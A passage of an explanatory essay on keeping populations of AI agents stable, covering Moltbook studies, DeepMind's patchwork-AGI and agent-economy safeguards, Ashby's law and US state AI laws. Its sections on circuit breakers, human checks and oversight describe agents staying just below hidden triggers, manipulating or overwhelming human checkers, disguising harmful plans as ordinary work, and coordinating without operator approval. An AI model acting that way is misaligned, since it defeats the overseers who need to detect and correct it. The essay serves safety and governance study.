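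A person had to correct the book's price, whereas the high petrol prices seem to have held because of how the participants responded to each other. A stable but harmful price also needs active control, but someone has to look for the harm because there is no breakdown to notice. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords were sharing private data through the software. A settlement proposed in November 2025 restricted the data that the software could use and provided for a monitor to check compliance.

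### Moltbook and AI agents at large

Programs that set prices or send packets each do one narrow job. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, provides early evidence of how large numbers of language-model agents behave without a common task. The agents write posts, comment on each other's posts and vote on them.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that more than two million agents had registered within weeks. Li and colleagues represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers, then averaged these lists for each day. The daily average hardly moved after the first few days. Individual posts stayed very different from each other, new phrases kept replacing old ones, and the agents did not drift towards a common view.

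The agents also had almost no effect on each other. To test whether agents learned from votes, Li and colleagues compared each run of ten posts by an agent with its next run. The posts shifted toward the agent's own popular ones no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts did not shift toward that post any more than toward posts it had not commented on. Different agents received the most attention from day to day, and no lasting leaders appeared.

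An average can stay steady even if nothing corrects it. If each post varies by one unit around a typical value, the average of 10,000 independent posts varies by only a hundredth of a unit. Moltbook's steadiness may therefore reflect little more than many agents continuing to do what their models and instructions made them do. Li and colleagues did not test how the network responds to a shock, so its resilience is unknown.

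This independence contrasts with the experiments in which whole groups settled on one of two options. On Moltbook, an agent sees a few posts and can write whatever it likes. Putting many agents in constant contact is evidently not enough to make them conform.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, mapped who commented on whom across about 40,000 accounts and 1.5 million comments. The network had a densely connected core of 343 accounts, or 0.9 per cent of the total. When they removed 20 per cent of the accounts at random, 78 per cent of the original number were still linked in one group, which was nearly all that remained. Removing the 1 per cent that had commented on the most other accounts left only 75 per cent linked, and removing the top 20 per cent left 15 per cent.

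Li and colleagues' finding of no lasting leaders is compatible with Sodano and colleagues' finding of a tiny core. Li and colleagues measured who received attention each day, while the accounts that mattered most in Sodano and colleagues' analysis were those that wrote comments over the whole period. A few very active commenters can keep a network connected without anyone following them.

Some of those commenters may not have been real participants. In Sodano and colleagues' data, one account wrote about 121,000 comments, 8 per cent of the total, while at least half of all accounts wrote one comment or none. If such an account was sending spam, removing it would cut links on the map that carried no real exchange. "Fragile" here also means only that the map falls into pieces; the agents would carry on and might form new links.

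There are good reasons to doubt both papers' premise that Moltbook is a society made up only of AI agents. In early February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that the site had no way to check whether an account was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate agents that ran by themselves, which tend to post at regular intervals, from those that people were prompting. Li could not trace any of the episodes that had made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion, to an agent that was clearly acting alone. Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human prompting, but people certainly wrote many of the agents' instructions and could change them at any time.

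Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can stabilise themselves. Whatever stability it had came mostly from agents ignoring each other, and its operators also intervened, taking the site offline for repairs within days of launch. Other reports from 2026 describe deployed agents coordinating in ways their operators had not approved, but they are too few and too selective to show how often this happens.

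## Proposals for keeping a population of AI systems stable

The internet got its congestion rule only after it had begun to collapse, and individual US shares got trading pauses only after the crash of 2010. People who want engineered stability for AI want rules in place before the first large failure. The most detailed plan is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind researchers.

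### General ability from a network of narrower agents

Most safety methods deal with one model from one developer, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that can together do what people can do, although no single agent can. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, none of four agents can produce a financial report alone, so the first has the second find company filings, the third extract the figures and the fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the summary.

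Cost is one reason to expect many specialized AI systems, since a business won't pay for the most capable model on every task if a cheaper specialist is good enough. Shared communication standards also let agents find each other and pass on work, so improving the connections between agents could add as much general ability as improving the agents themselves.

The change could be sudden, for example if someone released better software for dividing work among agents. It could also go unnoticed, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, in many fields, and for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

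Part of their case is out of date. They cited evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours, but the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes a single general model a more likely route to AGI than it seemed then. But developers are also combining agents on a larger scale. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently set about 10,000 agents to work on one problem. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) also expect that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. Most of the proposed safeguards would be useful either way, since general models would have to deal with each other too.

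The hypothesis also complicates the idea of a balance of power. If a network of agents began to pursue its own goals, it would count as one party, even if the agents had thousands of different owners. A world that looked multipolar might then have a dominant party that nobody had set up.

### Planned and unplanned agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, classifies markets of AI agents by their origin and their permeability. A market can be planned, or it can grow unplanned as more people use agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy easily affect each other. A test market with play money is planned and almost impermeable. Agents that shop with their owners' bank cards belong to an unplanned, permeable economy, which is the likely result if nobody intervenes, according to the paper.

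Permeability is a form of coupling. A crash in a sealed market would hurt nobody outside it, but the market would be useless because its agents could not buy anything that people want. The paper therefore suggests partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents and human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. No company could put up such a barrier alone, because other companies' agents would still connect the agent and human economies, and a company that restricted its own agents might lose customers.

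A planned market could also treat people more equally. Suppose two people's agents are trying to book the same holiday apartment. The agent whose owner cares less can accept a payment to give way, then spend it later on something its owner cares about more. If every agent started with the same budget, rich owners could not always outbid the others.

But equal budgets would not make up for unequal agents. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a trial in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. A market like this could be very stable, partly because the people it served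 badly would not know they had a reason to complain.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues for planning, using the example of an imaginary fleet of 100 fishing boats. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten bring home the only catch, so fewer boats are likely to turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved agents will similarly lose out to less scrupulous ones. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents meet as in the values of each model. Like the earlier selection argument, this holds only where good behaviour puts an agent at a net disadvantage, which the proposed market rules are meant to remove.

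### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards. Market design sets the rules for how agents deal with each other. Baseline agent safety sets conditions that each agent must meet before it enters the market, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch. Monitoring means watching for trouble while the market runs. Regulation adds liability, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can gather. The first two layers are mostly standing rules, monitoring is active steering, and regulation combines the two.

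Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. All four together will miss only one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but still one in ten if a shared weakness makes them miss the same events. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their plan depends on the layers failing largely independently, but they would also use AIs to judge agents' work and to monitor the market. If those AIs run on the same models as the agents, a message that deceives an agent may also deceive its judge.

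Insulation is the first part of market design. Agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and people check their code, payments and messages before these take effect in the outside world. Human checks take time, unlike the gateways, which work instantly. If 1,000 agents each made one request a minute and each check took 30 seconds, 500 people would have to be checking requests at all times. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a capable system might overwhelm its human checkers or manipulate them.

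Fees would make agents pay for harm they cause to others. For example, if an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent identical to what it already holds, everyone's searches become slower and less accurate. That agent would pay a high fee, while an agent that adds something new would pay little.

Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, which drives customers away. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for. This should work if an unsafe agent would harm the customers themselves. If the harm falls on other people, customers have little reason to pay, and someone would have to make the certificate compulsory.

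Circuit breakers slow or stop activity automatically. One might trip if transactions between agents rose suddenly or if a group of agents took an unusual share of computing power. It would first raise fees or limit speed for the agents involved and, as a last resort, pause all non-essential activity. After a halt, the market would reopen fully only once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

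Agents that knew what triggers a pause could keep their activity just below that level, so Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to keep the triggers hidden and change them. This might also prevent the rush to sell that many people blame for the failure of China's trading pause in 2016. But honest users could not plan for a pause, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the operator was applying the rule fairly.

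A reputation system needs lasting identities. Each agent would have an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner, so an expelled agent could not return under another name. Agents with good records would get access to more sensitive work. However, a good record on small tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a task where it could gain a thousand times more by cheating.

For such tasks, an agent would also have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. If overseers catch one offence in five and offenders keep what they gain, a deposit of $10,000 deters only offences worth less than $2,000. A deposit of any size would fail to deter an agent that didn't care about money.

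The audit log records every transaction and decision. Each entry carries a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes its code, which then no longer fits the entries after it. Investigators can therefore trace a harmful result back through a long chain of agents. The log can help people prevent a given kind of failure only after it has happened once.

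| Measure | Kind of control | Speed | What it misses | Operator | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Standing rule, with steering where people approve actions | Instant at gateways, slow at human checks | Agents outside the market | Market operator | Trouble spreads to the human economy |
| Fees for harm | Standing rule | Instant | Harm that nobody has priced | Market operator | Agents ignore harm, or useful work costs too much |
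| Circuit breakers | Standing rule to stop, steering to restart | Seconds or less | Slow harm, and activity just below a trigger | Market operator | A cascade continues, or a false alarm halts useful services |
| Reputation and deposits | Standing rule, with steering where an overseer judges conduct | After the first offence | One very profitable betrayal | Registry and AI overseers | Bad agents keep their access, or honest ones lose it |
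| Audit log | Standing rule to record, steering to investigate | Instant to record, slow to investigate | Whatever agents do elsewhere | Market operator and investigators | Nobody can trace the harm |
| Monitoring | Active steering | As fast as the overseers | Harmful behaviour that looks normal | Independent overseers and their AI tools | Damage grows unseen |
| Liability and insurance | Standing rules, which courts and insurers apply case by case | Months or years for courts, sooner for insurers | Harm with no identifiable owner | Courts and insurers | Victims bear the cost |

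The fastest measures deal only with dangers their designers could describe in advance. Most also need a central operator to run the registry, the log and the pauses, which creates a new risk of concentrated power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people or AIs who took control of these systems could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They also acknowledge many of their measures still need to be developed.

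### The Singapore principle

The 2026 Singapore Consensus defines multi-agent stability as resilience to failures caused by interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and cascades. It recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and that companies deploying agents test how they behave together, even if each agent has passed its own tests. It also recommends that developers and deployers share responsibility for controls on the whole system.

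Some companies already use standing rules of this kind. Tencent gives each agent its own operating-system core, so that a failure in one does not bring down the others on the same machine. Anthropic limits how many agents can run in one session and how far they can pass work down a chain. If every agent can start five helpers, a three-step chain produces at most 155 helpers, while a ten-step chain can produce about 12 million.

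These rules cover agents that run on one company's systems. Testing how different companies' agents interact is harder, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. The Consensus accepts that no single party can secure the whole system. But when everyone shares a responsibility, there is a risk that no one will act on it, as happened in the teams of Claude agents that built the sepsis program.

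### How many responses a controller needs

Before Ross Ashby and Mark Gardner found that large random systems suddenly become unstable, Ashby had worked out a limit on what any controller can do. He published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

Suppose a controller has R responses to D kinds of disturbance, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each kind. Each response can then produce the outcome the controller wants for only one kind of disturbance, so the controller needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance. If it has fewer, it must use some response for at least D/R kinds, which leads to at least that many different outcomes. With 20 kinds of disturbance and five responses, the controller gets the outcome it wants for at most five kinds, and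 it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below four.

One response can sometimes deal with many disturbances. Cutting the power stops almost any fault in a data centre, but it also stops all the useful work. A controller with only crude responses often has to choose between letting a fault continue and shutting down something people need.

The number of combined states grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents that can each be in one of two states have 1,024 combined states, and 30 have more than a billion. Most of these would need no response, but a controller has to recognise the ones that do. Davenport estimates, without measurements, that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he therefore thinks governments should outlaw large swarms.

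Ashby's law leaves other options. Rules can reduce the number of actions available to agents, although suppressing a system's variation can also make it fragile. AI monitors can give the controller more responses. People can also accept a wider range of outcomes. Jacobson's congestion rule instead put a small controller in every computer, so the number of controllers grew with the number of senders. This worked because each computer could reduce its own contribution to congestion by sending less. It would not work for a harm that no agent could detect from its own position.

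A controller also has to respond in time. Suppose that a disturbance x grows at g times its size, and that the controller pushes back with strength k in proportion to what it saw a time τ ago:

dx/dt = g x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The disturbance can die away only if its growth rate g multiplied by the controller's delay τ is less than 1, however strong the correction k is. If the delay is longer, a weak correction lets the disturbance grow, and a strong one arrives so late that it overshoots and causes growing swings. For a fault that doubles every minute, g is 0.69 per minute, so the controller has to act on information less than 1.4 minutes old. If the fault doubles every second, the limit is 1.4 seconds, which is too short for most human decisions. A controller that can predict the disturbance can tolerate a longer delay, but prediction is difficult when the agents are more capable than the controller.

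Greater capability also makes disturbances harder to recognise. If an AI can make a harmful plan look like ordinary work, its overseers may have the right response but not know when to use it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AIs could oversee stronger ones, but say more research is needed on whether this is safe.

Under Ashby's law, a controller can be less intelligent than what it controls if it limits the available options, as a bank vault does with burglars. *Virtual Agent Economies* notes that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often have to put safeguards in place beforehand. The faster and more capable the agents are, the more their control has to consist of rules set in advance. But more capable agents are also more likely to find options that the rule-makers missed.

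### What the law covers

Two American state laws regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

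SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. An interaction between AI systems could therefore fall under the law if it led to an incident of that size and a developer's model contributed materially. The law does not require anyone to test how models from different developers behave together. Harm that builds up through many small events does not meet the definition. Lost share value does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash like the one in 2010 would not qualify on that ground.

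The RAISE Act also focuses on developers. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* pointed out that the version before the amendments does not regulate companies that deploy AI, or ordinary users, as a separate class, and the amended act is still about developers. It gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it knows how trouble spreads from firm to firm, but its rules have to stay within the act's focus on developers.

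Checks are limited even for single developers. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53 and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

General laws on fraud, hacking and price-fixing can apply to dealings between AI agents, but a court has to identify a person or company that is responsible. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that under the federal hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, is the one who accesses a computer. Techdirt commented that the hard part is working out which person. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

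Tomašev and colleagues would hold a group of agents liable as a single body, somewhat as the law does with a company. But unlike a company, a group that forms for an afternoon has no registered name or assets from which to pay damages, unless rules on identity and deposits already apply to it.

Some rules for interactions are coming from outside legislatures. An industry body with 40 members governs the standard that agents use to spend money, and the US government had issued no rules by late August, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). *Agents of Chaos* reports that the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Those are foundations for a reputation system, but they don't provide a circuit breaker or anyone to operate it.

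Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide the powers of governance among different institutions, as financial markets do when an exchange pauses trading, a regulator investigates and a court awards damages. Dividing these powers would avoid having a single operator that someone could capture, but the institutions would have to act together within seconds, which stock exchanges failed to do in 2010.
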